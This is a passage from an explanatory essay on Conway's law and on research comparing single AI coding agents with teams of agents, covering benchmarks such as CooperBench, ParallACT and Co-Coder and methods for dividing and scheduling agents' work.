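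| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system (similar size) | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The loosely organised project had the lower figure for all five types of product. If each result were a coin toss, this would happen about 3% of the time. The largest ratio in MacCormack and colleagues' table is about six, although they wrote of differences of up to a factor of eight. A factor of six is still a large difference between two programs that do much the same thing.

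Gnumeric's propagation cost is high for an open-source product, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One developer had made almost 40% of the changes and four had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the busiest developer had made less than 7%. A few people did most of the work on Gnumeric and produced a tightly connected program, which fits Conway's law, though the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the anomaly. StarCalc also has the highest figure in its column, so spreadsheets may simply be harder to divide, a possibility that MacCormack and colleagues raised.

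The study's more basic limitation is that nobody recorded who talked to whom. Volunteers and company teams also differ in their aims, their location and who has authority over them, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

### What 142 studies found

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the ties among a product's makers match the dependencies in the product, which it called mirroring. It counted communication, working for the same firm and working in the same place as ties. Among the studies that tested only whether mirroring existed, 70% of those on firms and industries found strong evidence for it, 22% found partial evidence and 8% found none. Of those on open collaborative projects, most of which were software projects, 56% did not support it.

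The last figure doesn't contradict the matched pairs, in which open-source projects provided the support (Baldwin worked on both papers), because the two measure different things. The matched pairs show that loose organisations tend to make loosely connected products. Mirroring in the stricter sense requires particular groups to correspond to particular modules, and three of the open-source studies in the review looked for this and didn't find it. A program can be quite modular even if everyone works on all of it.

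Colfer and Baldwin suggest that contributors to these projects often coordinate through the code. They look at its current state, change something, submit the change and see what happens. Biologists call this stigmergy when insects do it. In some programming contests, competitors could copy and alter each other's entries, and the winning program contained the work of dozens of people. But stigmergy works only when each contributor can choose what to do without knowing what others are about to do.

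The percentages should be read with some caution, because they count studies without weighing their quality, and software and cars make up a large share of the sample. Still, the gap between 70% and 8% is good evidence that mirroring is common in firms, though not universal.

### Does a mismatch do any harm?

Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and others (2006) worked out which developers on one software project needed to coordinate because their tasks depended on each other, and compared this with who actually did. If ten pairs need to coordinate and six do, for example, the match is 60%. MacCormack and colleagues report that developers completed tasks faster when the match was closer. They also cite a study of a jet engine, in which engineers were more likely to miss a necessary conversation when dividing the work had put the dependency across a boundary between groups and between systems.

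Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) found that in Windows Vista, measures of the organisation behind each part, such as how many engineers had worked on it, predicted failures better than measures of the code did. This suggests that organisation matters for quality, though a difficult part might attract both more engineers and more bugs. The study did not test whether Vista's structure copied Microsoft's.

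*A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in Technical Architectures* (Grewe, 2025) tests Conway's claim more directly. Grewe found a strong statistical association between how modular a program is and how modular the network of its developers is. The result is hard to interpret because he counted two developers as linked if they had recently changed the same code. Four people who never speak to each other would have no links if each worked in a separate file, but would all be linked if they worked in the same one. The code's structure can therefore change the measured "organisation" even when communication stays the same. Grewe also found that concentrating too much expertise in a few people was associated with worse architecture. This counts slightly against Brooks's view, although knowing most of the code is not the same as being in charge of the design.

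### Which causes which?

A match between product and organisation doesn't show that the organisation shaped the product. MacCormack and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. Developers who rarely meet may create fewer connections between their parts without intending to. Or the leaders of an open-source project may make it modular on purpose, because volunteers won't contribute to a program they must understand in full. They added that volunteers might choose to join only projects already modular. In that case, successful open-source projects would be modular even if scattered teams had no effect on design.

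A product's structure can also shape organisations. After IBM introduced the modular System/360, specialised firms began making individual modules, and the computer industry gradually divided along module boundaries. Sanchez and Mahoney (1996) wrote that "products design organizations" (quoted in *Architectural Correspondence or Architectural Misting*).

The best evidence that organisation shapes design, as Conway claimed, is probably Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's 1990 study of firms that made photolithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. A different firm took the lead with each new generation of equipment. Henderson and Clark traced this to changes in how the components were linked. The established firms had organised themselves, and what they paid attention to, around the old links. The study covers only one industry, but there the organisation came first and the design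 problem changed afterwards.

If organisation shapes design, a company can arrange its teams to get the architecture it wants. Programmers call this the inverse Conway manoeuvre. Kelly, in *Empirical research supports Conway's Law*, infers that if the law holds, designing software starts with the organisation. For example, a clinic that wanted one part of its system to handle everything about time would give that work to one team.

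This doesn't remove the need for an architect, because somebody has to know which architecture the company wants before arranging the teams to match. It also goes badly if that person is wrong about where the dependencies are. Colfer and Baldwin describe how Chrysler gave the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee to an outside supplier, with explicit specifications for how they should fit the car. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed and the two firms had to start again. The second attempt worked, but by then the engineers were meeting in person and phoning each other every day.

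The firm that assembles the whole product also usually needs to know about more than its own share of the work. Stefano Brusoni and colleagues, whose research Colfer and Baldwin discuss, found that firms coordinating many suppliers of a modular product had to understand a wide range of technologies they didn't make themselves, so knowledge was divided much less than tasks were.

### Four agents and a booking system

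Everything so far concerns people, and Colfer and Baldwin explicitly limited their review to ties between people. Applying Conway's argument to AI agents is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since agents also need some channel for agreeing on an interface. *The Specification Gap* makes this comparison, treating the agents as the organisation and the shared specification as its communication.

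Agents can communicate through several kinds of channel, including the prompt, which is the text an agent receives at the start, and shared files, such as a list of project rules that every agent reads. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) mentions systems in which agents chat, exchange formal documents or all read from a common store of knowledge. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025) describes agents that publish messages to a common pool and subscribe only to the ones relevant to their role.

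Suppose the clinic already has its patient records and wants four agents to build the rest: bookings, no-shows, the waiting list and reminders. The design without a loop has four interfaces, because the other three parts all use bookings, and no-shows also notifies the waiting list when a slot becomes free.

In a flat team, each agent builds one part and can message any other agent. The four agents have six channels between them, one for every possible interface, so no design is ruled out. But the reminders agent might ask the waiting-list agent for direct access to its data because that is the quickest way to finish, and nobody could refuse on behalf of the whole system. I expect the four parts would have more links than they need, much like the products of the tightly knit companies.

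In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one hands over. *HyperAgent* (2025) lists this as a common arrangement. Four agents in a chain have only three channels, so no order can cover all four interfaces. If the order is bookings, no-shows, waiting list, reminders, then the reminders agent can learn about appointments only through the no-shows and waiting list parts, which have nothing to do with reminders. The system will probably become a pipeline, in which a change to the no-shows part can stop the reminders from going out.

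With an orchestrator, one of the four agents plans and the other three build. The Jargon File's entry for *Conway's Law* quotes Tom Cheatham's joke that a group of *N* people will write a compiler with *N* − 1 passes, because someone has to be the manager. The orchestrator would have to combine two of the clinic's parts, and could sensibly pair no-shows with the waiting list. If the three workers can't see each other's code or exchange messages, they can agree only on what the orchestrator has told them. The system should then have three clearly separate modules with few stray links, but anything the orchestrator left out, such as the time zone, is likely to cause a mismatch.

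These predictions could fail for reasons that don't apply to human teams. If all the agents can read the same code, they can get information from it even when the team's structure doesn't connect them. The reminders agent at the end of the chain could look up how bookings stores its times, though it couldn't ask for a change. These agents resemble open-source volunteers more than employees, and mirroring fails most often in open-source projects. Agents that work in isolated copies of the code can't see each other's changes until somebody merges the copies.

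Agents running the same model may also make the same choice without communicating, as Brooks's two competing teams did on most of System/360. But Mediratta and colleagues' experiment showed that they can't rely on this.

AI agents are also much easier to reorganise than people. Conway thought that people cling to their first design partly because giving it up is painful and expensive. An orchestrator can dismiss all its workers and divide the job differently a minute later. This is the sort of flexibility Conway wanted, but it helps only if the orchestrator notices that the first division was bad.

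### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested whether software written by agents copies the agents' communication structure. The closest is *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (2025), which compared one agent with a group of agents at producing architecture diagrams. The single agent's diagrams were clearer, more consistent and more feasible, while the group's were broader and more complex. This is consistent with Brooks's view that a design is more coherent when it comes from one mind. But it doesn't test Conway's law, which is about how the connections among several designers affect what they design.

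*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how varying the connections between agents, and how much they remember, affects whether they settle on a shared convention. Storing times in UTC is a convention of this kind, but the agents in that study were not building software.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could split a program's requirements randomly and equally among four agents running the same model, and let the agents work out the modules. For each run, the researchers would pick three of the six pairs of agents at random and allow only those pairs to exchange messages. Of the 20 possible choices, 12 form a chain, four form a star with one agent in the middle, and four leave one agent cut off. The researchers would then check whether pairs that could exchange messages had created more interfaces between their parts than pairs that could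 not. Because the pairs would be chosen at random, a difference could not come from the problem itself or from agents choosing whom to work with. The researchers would also need to test whether each program worked.

In half of the runs, every agent should be able to read all the code, to see whether that makes the message channels irrelevant. To test whether architecture also shapes communication, the researchers could fix the interfaces in advance, let the agents message anyone, and see whether the messages follow the interfaces.

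## What is lost when two AI agents build parts that interact?

Three experiments from 2026 compare a pair of AI agents with a single agent that does the whole job. They test whether the two agents' parts work together, regardless of how the software is structured. The pair does worse in all three, but the researchers explain the loss differently.

### Two features for the same program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to add one feature each to an existing program. The benchmark has 652 such tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Eight of the researchers wrote the features and tests, and sorted the features into 34 pools. Each pair of features in a pool is one task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. For each pool, they also wrote a version of the program with all its features, which proves that any two of them can coexist.

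The features overlap by design. When the researchers wrote a solution for each feature separately, the two solutions clashed in 77% of the tasks. But the features are small. Each takes about 52 changed lines on average, in one or two files.

Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears automatically in the recipient's next prompt. At the end, git, the standard version-control tool, merges the two sets of changes. If git can't, a very small language model tries to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation. Joint success is the share of trials in which the merged program passes both features' tests. For comparison, a single agent works on both features.

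These are the results for the five models that Khatua and colleagues tested, calculated from their counts of successes:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeed 25% of the time when two work together, about half the rate of one agent. But their abstract gives an average loss of 30%, which none of the obvious calculations produces. The average fall is 15 percentage points, the average of the last column is 43%, and the five models' total successes fall from 1,039 to 558, a loss of 46%.

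They also calculated a loss that gives easy and hard tasks equal weight. They rated each task's difficulty by how often the models failed it when working alone, divided the tasks into ten levels, and compared the success rates across all ten. By this measure the models lost between 32% and 54%, with an overall loss of 41%. So 30% is a reasonable minimum but understates the typical loss. For the two strongest models, "a bit less than half" is a better summary.

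The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when a task is easy. On hard tasks, a single agent nearly always fails too, so splitting the work between two agents can't lower the success rate much.

The problem seems to grow with more agents. In a small trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected because more features have to work. If each agent's part had the same independent chance of working, a 69% success rate with two agents would imply 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were much lower, which is consistent with Brooks's count of communication channels. But the tasks came from just three sets of features.

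In May, CooperBench (2026) reported a newer run with a much smaller gap, in which one agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two agents on 51%. Using two agents therefore does not always halve the success rate. The two agents could share code through git in this run, so the improvement may come from that, from the choice of model or from both.

### Agreeing on where but not on what

Letting the agents talk to each other made almost no difference to their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 28% of the time with or without messages. The average over all five models was 17% with messages and 18% without, although some models spent as much as a fifth of their steps communicating.

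The messages did stop some clashes. When git alone merged the work, the GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20% of the time if they could talk and 14% if they couldn't. The advantage disappeared once later merging steps resolved the simpler clashes. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to write. Agents that named exact files and lines avoided overlapping edits, but two edits in different places can still be incompatible.

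One of their examples comes from Jinja, a library for filling in templates. It has a function that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, for treating "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The other had to add an option for reversing the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers. The second agent added both options to its copy to avoid a clash, and told the first that the option for capital letters was on by default. Neither noticed the mistake. The clinic's agents made the same kind of error with time zones, but they had no way to message each other.

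The researchers also read 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. In the remaining 26%, an agent failed to pass on information, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Khatua and colleagues conclude that current agents lack social intelligence.

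That may be partly right, but the set-up also made coordination hard. An agent could not see its partner's code, so it could not check whether a promised change had been made. The paper contrasts the agents with human teams, but no pairs of people attempted the tasks. The main results also can't show how much of the loss would remain if both agents had known the whole job, because neither received the other's feature description.

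### Half a class each

*The Specification Gap* looks at what the agents know before they start. Two agents each write half of a class, which is a bundle of data and the functions that use it. They write alternate functions without communicating, and a program then joins the halves. The experiment uses Claude Sonnet 4 and 51 classes from an existing benchmark. The score is the average share of tests that a class passes, a more lenient measure than joint success.

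The specification came in four levels of detail. The most detailed version might include an instruction to add a job to the "job_listings list". The two least detailed versions omitted how the class stores its data.

| What the agents receive | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 89% | 58% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 78% | 43% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66% | 37% |
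| Names of the functions and their inputs | 56% | 25% |

Both columns fall by about 33 points from top to bottom, so a vague specification hurts one agent as much as two. The gap between one agent and two stays at about 30 points. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gap was 32 points.

This gap depends on two choices the experimenter made. The first was to instruct one agent to store data in lists and the other to store it in dictionaries. A program searches a list item by item, but it looks up an item in a dictionary by a key, such as a student's name. Code written for one usually crashes when given the other.

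The second was to hide the constructor, the code that sets up a class's data. The single agent could see, for example, that the collection of students starts as an empty dictionary, but the pair had to guess.

In one case, the agents wrote a class that keeps students' marks and has 31 tests. Given only the function names, one agent stored students, courses and scores in three lists, and the other used three dictionaries. Their combined code passed no tests, while a single agent with the full specification passed 30. The first agent's function for adding a student also didn't match the specification. It took a student number and a name instead of a name, a year and a subject.

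### How much of the gap is coordination?

A follow-up experiment on 50 classes separates the hidden constructor from the division of work. It gives average scores over the four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 61% |
| Two agents | 57% | 41% |

Hiding the constructor lowers a single agent's score by 11 points, which *The Specification Gap* attributes to missing information. Dividing the work between two agents lowers the score by 16 points even when both can see the constructor, which the paper attributes to coordination. Together, these losses would account for 27 of the 31 points between 72% and 41%. The other four are lost only when the constructor is hidden and the work is also divided.

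The experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that coordination is the larger problem and that the imposed habits did not create it. The agents who could see the constructor still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries. An agent could see a constructor with an empty dictionary and be told both to leave it unchanged and to use lists. The single agent had no such conflict, so the 16 points include the harm done by the instructions. Measuring the effect of coordination alone would have required a pair with no imposed habits, which the experiment didn't include.

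In practice, agents have different habits, for example because their owners write different prompts. But two copies of the same model with the same prompt would probably agree more often than this pair.

A third agent had to combine and repair the two halves of a class, which the pair had written from the function names alone. Its classes passed 53% of the tests when it had only the same list of names and 89% when it had the full specification, about the same as classes written by a single agent from the start.

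In another part of the experiment, this agent was given a list of clashes produced by a program that compares the two halves. At the lowest level of detail, the program was right 29 of the 30 times it predicted a failure. But the list didn't improve the agent's results, which stayed at 53% without the full specification and fell to 82% with it. Someone who learns that half of the clinic's system uses local time and half uses UTC still doesn't know which half to change.

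The merging agent's success with the full specification is unsurprising, because it knew everything a single agent would know and was free to rewrite the class. The result shows that one agent can repair a bad division when it can take in the whole job, though it has to redo much of the work. This may not work for the programs people most want to divide, which, unlike a single class, don't fit easily into one prompt.

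### Seven ways to divide two requests

Mediratta and colleagues tested more arrangements, with newer models. Each of the 155 tasks in their benchmark, ParallACT, pairs a request from a collection of real programming tasks with a second request that affects the same code. The researchers wrote 27 of the pairs, and the model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the rest, which the researchers checked by hand.

In the 85 tasks labeled contradictory, the natural solutions to the two requests clash. The label is a little misleading, since one program can always satisfy both. For example, the automation tool Ansible has a function that checks whether a word can be the name of a variable. One request was to reject words with non-English letters and a few reserved words such as "True". The other was to add an option that accepts names with dots in them, like "foo.bar". A joint solution splits the name at the dots and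 applies the stricter rules to each piece. Working separately, one agent rewrote the function without the option, and the other added the option to the old version. Each version passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two worked.

The other 70 tasks are complementary, meaning that one part needs something from the other. In one task, the first agent's code has to identify a type of network switch, and the second agent's code has to use that result to identify the switch's software.

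The table shows joint success. The open-weight columns are averages for three models that anyone can download, each run in two agent programs.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| An orchestrator gives each request to a separate agent | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
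| Two agents know both requests and can talk | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent finishes, then the other starts | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents can talk but know only their own request | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Each agent knows only that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Neither agent knows about the other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted only 85 of the tasks, and these were easier on average, so comparing results within a column is safer than comparing them between models. Its samples are also small. It had 50 contradictory tasks, so the difference between 62% and 58% is two tasks.

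On contradictory tasks, the drop in success from one agent to two that don't know about each other is far too large to be chance, and it also appears in all six open-weight combinations. Lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. When Mediratta and colleagues let each Opus agent run the tests for its own request, each agent's code passed those tests in 98% of contradictory tasks, but the combined code passed in only 38%. One agent with both sets of tests succeeded in 98%.

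With Opus 4.8, an orchestrator that wrote no code itself lost little or nothing compared with a single agent. The differences of four and nine points could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. With the open-weight models, the orchestrator did clearly worse than a single agent, by 14 points on contradictory tasks and 13 on complementary ones. The stronger model may be better at writing instructions for two workers. The orchestrators could also run their workers one after the other, so some of their success may come from working in sequence rather than from planning.

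### What went wrong

When a single Opus agent failed, it had nearly always misunderstood a request or put code in the wrong place. Pairs of agents mostly failed in other ways. In 58% of their failures on contradictory tasks, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two halves passed. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of those cases.

Those clashes are at least easy to notice. In a real project, git would stop the merge and someone would have to resolve them. ParallACT instead used a very small model trained to resolve simple clashes, which raised the success of unaware Opus pairs on contradictory tasks only from 14% to 16%. A stronger model that knew both requests might do much better, as the merging agent did in *The Specification Gap*, so a team that repaired visible clashes could probably succeed more than 16% of the time. Such repairs help less with complementary tasks,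 where most failures came from code that merged without warning.

Messages helped Opus pairs a little at most. The agents usually discussed the right thing, and on contradictory tasks they reached a definite agreement in 59% of conversations. But they read fewer than a quarter of messages before making their own first edit, and left about a third unread. ParallACT's agents had to fetch their messages, which might partly explain why messages helped so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because CooperBench delivered messages automatically and they didn't raise success there either.

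In 61% of the contradictory runs where the agents reached a definite agreement, they still produced clashing edits. Sometimes both wrote the agreed design into the same function with different variable names or quotation marks, and sometimes each left the merging to the other.

The hand-off avoids these problems because the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. But the second agent never receives the first agent's request, so it must work out from the code what to preserve, and it often fails to. On contradictory tasks, the second Opus agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23% of hand-offs. When it did, the code passed the first request's tests in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise.

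The edit history raised the share of these overwrites from 15% to 30% across the two kinds of task, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to help agents respect each other's work. The agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own request. Parnas found maintenance programmers undoing good decisions because nobody had explained them. These agents had the same problem, and needed to know the purpose of each change as well as what had changed.

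### Missing information or failed coordination?

When an agent has no way of knowing something its work depends on, a better specification can supply the missing information. Coordination fails when agents have the information they need and still make choices that don't fit together. Fixing that requires better agents or somebody with the authority to decide.

ParallACT gives the clearest evidence on this. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8's score fell from 62% to 16% when two agents unaware of each other replaced one. When both agents knew both requests and could talk, they reached 56%, recovering 40 of the 46 points lost. On complementary tasks, they recovered 26 of 29 points. The open-weight models recovered 29 of 41 points on contradictory tasks and 18 of 19 on complementary ones. Shared requests and communication therefore recovered most of the loss while the work stayed divided between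 two agents.

Information may not account for all the recovered points, because the agents who knew both requests were also told to solve them jointly, warned that both had to work after merging, and given a command that let them wait for a reply. In the ordinary messaging arrangement, agents could have told each other their requests, but they often used the channel poorly. Whether that counts as missing information or failed coordination is partly a matter of definition.

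Knowing both requests also changed how the agents divided the work. On contradictory tasks, they chose one agent to own the disputed code in 85% of conversations, and clashes fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without one, although agents may have found it easier to choose an owner on easier tasks. In 15% of conversations, one agent did everything and the other withdrew. On contradictory tasks, two agents together used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent, weighted by price.

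Even so, these results favour shared knowledge over a single worker. The successful arrangements were one agent doing everything, an orchestrator that knew both requests, two agents that both knew them, or a second agent that could see the first one's result. They differ in how many agents write code, but in each, at least one agent knows what both halves need or can read the finished half before writing the other. This is closer to Brooks's "very few minds" in agreement than to his one mind. The open-weight results suggest that coordination is still a separate problem for weaker models, which lost 12 points on contradictory tasks even when both agents knew everything.

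The evidence applies less to architecture, because no agent had to decide what the parts of a system should be. In CooperBench and ParallACT, the program already existed and each agent changed a small part of it. In *The Specification Gap*, somebody had already chosen the class and its functions. It was also easy to share everything, because there were only two short requests. With a hundred agents, each would have to read 99 other requests and work out which ones mattered.

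The researchers also chose work that a sensible architect would not have divided this way. Two changes to one function belong together, and in Parnas's terms they would usually fall within one module. A pair's failure at such tasks is therefore no evidence that agents would fail if the work were divided better. How often agents meet such overlaps in practice is a separate question. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had two agents work in parallel on Django, a popular web framework, without seeing each other's changes. According to Mediratta and colleagues, the agents interfered with each other in most of the tasks. That suggests the problem isn't confined to benchmarks designed to produce it, but the proportion depends on which tasks the researchers paired.

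Sharing the requests might not have helped the clinic either. Neither the request for bookings nor the request for no-shows mentions a time zone, so two agents could read both and still make different assumptions. A single agent would be more likely to get it right, if only because it would remember how it had stored the booking times when comparing them with the clock. For two agents to match that, one has to realise there is a decision to make and tell the other before either writes any code.

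## Can better division and coordination recover the loss?

Other researchers have tried to reduce this loss by choosing better boundaries between agents, controlling which agent edits what and when, or setting a program's structure before agents fill it in.

### Which tasks gain from several agents?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, an orchestrator directed them, they debated as equals, or they did some of both. A team had the same total budget of steps as a single agent, so each member could take fewer. The table shows how each benchmark's average score changed, relative to the single agent's:

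| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing bugs in existing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The financial score rose from 35% to 63% with an orchestrator, and the Minecraft score fell from 57% to 17% when the agents worked separately.

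A single agent doing financial analysis searched the news and then company filings, and could not search widely enough. A team could search both at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. When a team did the same job, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another, though every agent could already see it, and the crafting to a third. The team spent most of its effort on messages about a three-step job. In Simon's terms, the financial analysis was nearly decomposable, unlike the wall task.

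Fixing a bug is usually a single job too, so unsurprisingly no kind of team did better at it. But each model attempted only 20 tasks from each coding benchmark, too few to tell a 2% fall from no change.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. Office tasks were an exception, where teams of equals did slightly better than a single agent that already scored 63%. The pattern may come from the choice of benchmarks, since single agents scored low on financial analysis and web research, which are easy to divide.

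In the study, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Measured more simply, by the share of tasks failed, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

Team size also matters. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Brooks would have predicted roughly this, though tokens per agent don't show whether the applications worked.

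### Keeping coupled files together

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, built a program called Co-Coder that decides which files each agent should write. It starts from a blueprint, which lists the planned files, the functions in each and which files use which others. Co-Coder estimates how strongly two files are coupled from the names they share. It then looks for a division that keeps this total low:

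*T* = *W* + *αC*

*W* is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in order. *C* is the total coupling between files that belong to different agents, and *α* is the weight of the penalty for that coupling.

Suppose the clinic needs four files, each of which takes ten minutes to write. No-shows depends on bookings with a coupling of 8, reminders depends on patients with a coupling of 8, and reminders also depends on bookings with a coupling of 1. With *α* at 1, some possible divisions are:

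| Division | *W* | *C* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Four agents write one file each | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Bookings with no-shows, patients with reminders | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Bookings with patients, no-shows with reminders | 30 | 17 | 47 |

Two agents can therefore take about half as long as one, or longer than one, depending on where the boundary goes.

Real projects have too many possible divisions to compare them all, so Co-Coder uses a heuristic. It first assigns the hubs. Each file that more than 40% of the others use gets its own agent, and the files that use more than 40% of the others all go to a single agent. It then groups the remaining files so that a random walk along their dependencies tends to stay within a group. This automates Alexander's advice to let as few links as possible run between groups. Finally, it splits off some files that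 nothing else in their group needs, so that agents can write them in parallel.

An agent starts a file as soon as that file's dependencies are finished, so the agent can read their real interfaces. Afterwards, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent that owns the relevant file.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 28 Python projects, using the small model GPT-5 mini for all of them. The ten smaller projects average 243 lines of code, and the 18 larger ones average 2,371. The reported times don't include testing.

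| Arrangement | Smaller projects: tests passed | Time | Cost | Larger projects: tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57% | 13 min | $0.25 | 20% | 46 min | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 58% | 13 min | $0.36 | 23% | 30 min | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 54% | 9 min | $0.23 | 16% | 11 min | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68% | 7 min | $0.18 | 34% | 22 min | $0.67 |

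Here, divided work beat a single agent on correctness, time and cost. On the larger projects, using one agent per file cost 60% more than using a single agent and scored only three percentage points higher. The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is less informative because Claude Code ran on another company's small model. On one project it spent two cents per run and passed no tests, which looks more like stopping early than bad coordination.

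It is less clear that the grouping caused the improvement. On the larger projects, Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent grew with the number of dependencies per file, as expected if grouping helps. On the smaller ones, about three-quarters of the gain came from two projects. One of these, hone, had six files with only one dependency among them, so there were hardly any coupled files to keep together. The rounds of testing and repair may have helped there, and Yang and colleagues didn't test the grouping without them.

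A major advantage of grouping is that nobody has to know how the coupled parts, such as the clinic's bookings and no-shows, might conflict. But it doesn't help when almost every file depends on almost every other, because Co-Coder then puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work.

### Taking turns

Other methods leave the tasks as they are and control which agent may edit what, and when. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) treats this as scheduling. Each task has a list of the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. A planner assigns separate files to agents working at the same time, and merges each interface change before the work that depends on it. Engineers reorder tasks in the same way with a design structure matrix.

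Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, has nine scripted scenarios. The combined code worked in one scenario with no coordination, in four when agents received a warning after another agent's edit, and in all nine with the planner. But the agents were simulated and designed to follow the planner's instructions. If the lists are right and every agent follows the planner's instructions, agents with separate files can't clash, so the nine successes mainly confirm that the software works.

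Muku also ran real agents. One agent changed an invoice's amount from dollars to cents and renamed the field, while the other wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program failed in all 15 runs without coordination and all 15 with a warning, but worked in all 15 with the planner. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in three of five runs with the planner.

Scheduling may not be the cause of this large effect. The warning said only that a colleague might be editing something, while the planner told the second agent exactly how the field would change. Muku acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of scheduling from that of the added information. As with the paired requests in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, giving an agent the missing fact may account for most of the effect. A separate test of Muku's supports this. A team had chosen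 one of two equivalent login modules, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents picked the wrong module every time without a note of the decision, and never when they could read one.

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system in which each agent must submit a claim before editing, listing what it will change and what it might also need to change. A program with fixed rules compares the claims to determine whether two agents can work at once or one must wait. An agent may edit something it listed as a possible change only after a further check against the other agents' claims. Like one of Parnas's modules, each claim makes one worker responsible for part of the software, but it usually covers lines of code instead of a design decision.

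A first trial used only six pairs of features, so Nikolaev (2026) ran a larger one, reported in a second paper with the same main title. It used 30 pairs from CooperBench, half of them labelled as conflicting in the benchmark, and ran each pair three times in four arrangements. The strict version of Claim Plane reserves everything on both lists from the start, and the flexible version reserves only what the agent is sure to change.

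| Arrangement | All pairs succeeding | Conflicting pairs | Other pairs | Runs where one agent waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents work at once | 23% | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| Claim Plane, strict | 50% | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Claim Plane, flexible | 22% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Agents always take turns | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The strict version more than doubled the success rate of agents working at the same time, but it did so by making them take turns in nearly every run. Telling them to take turns worked equally well and cost about 2.5 cents per pair instead of 9, because nobody had to write declarations. Perfectly selecting which pairs needed to take turns would have kept the 50% success rate while letting half the pairs work at the same time, since the pairs without conflicts did just as well working simultaneously.

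The flexible version came closer to choosing the right pairs, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something undeclared. In 45 of those, the declaration named the right file but not the right lines. The study can't show how much time good selection would save, because the model requests ran one after another and Nikolaev only estimated the times. The 30 pairs also came from seven programming tasks, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

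### Fixing the structure first

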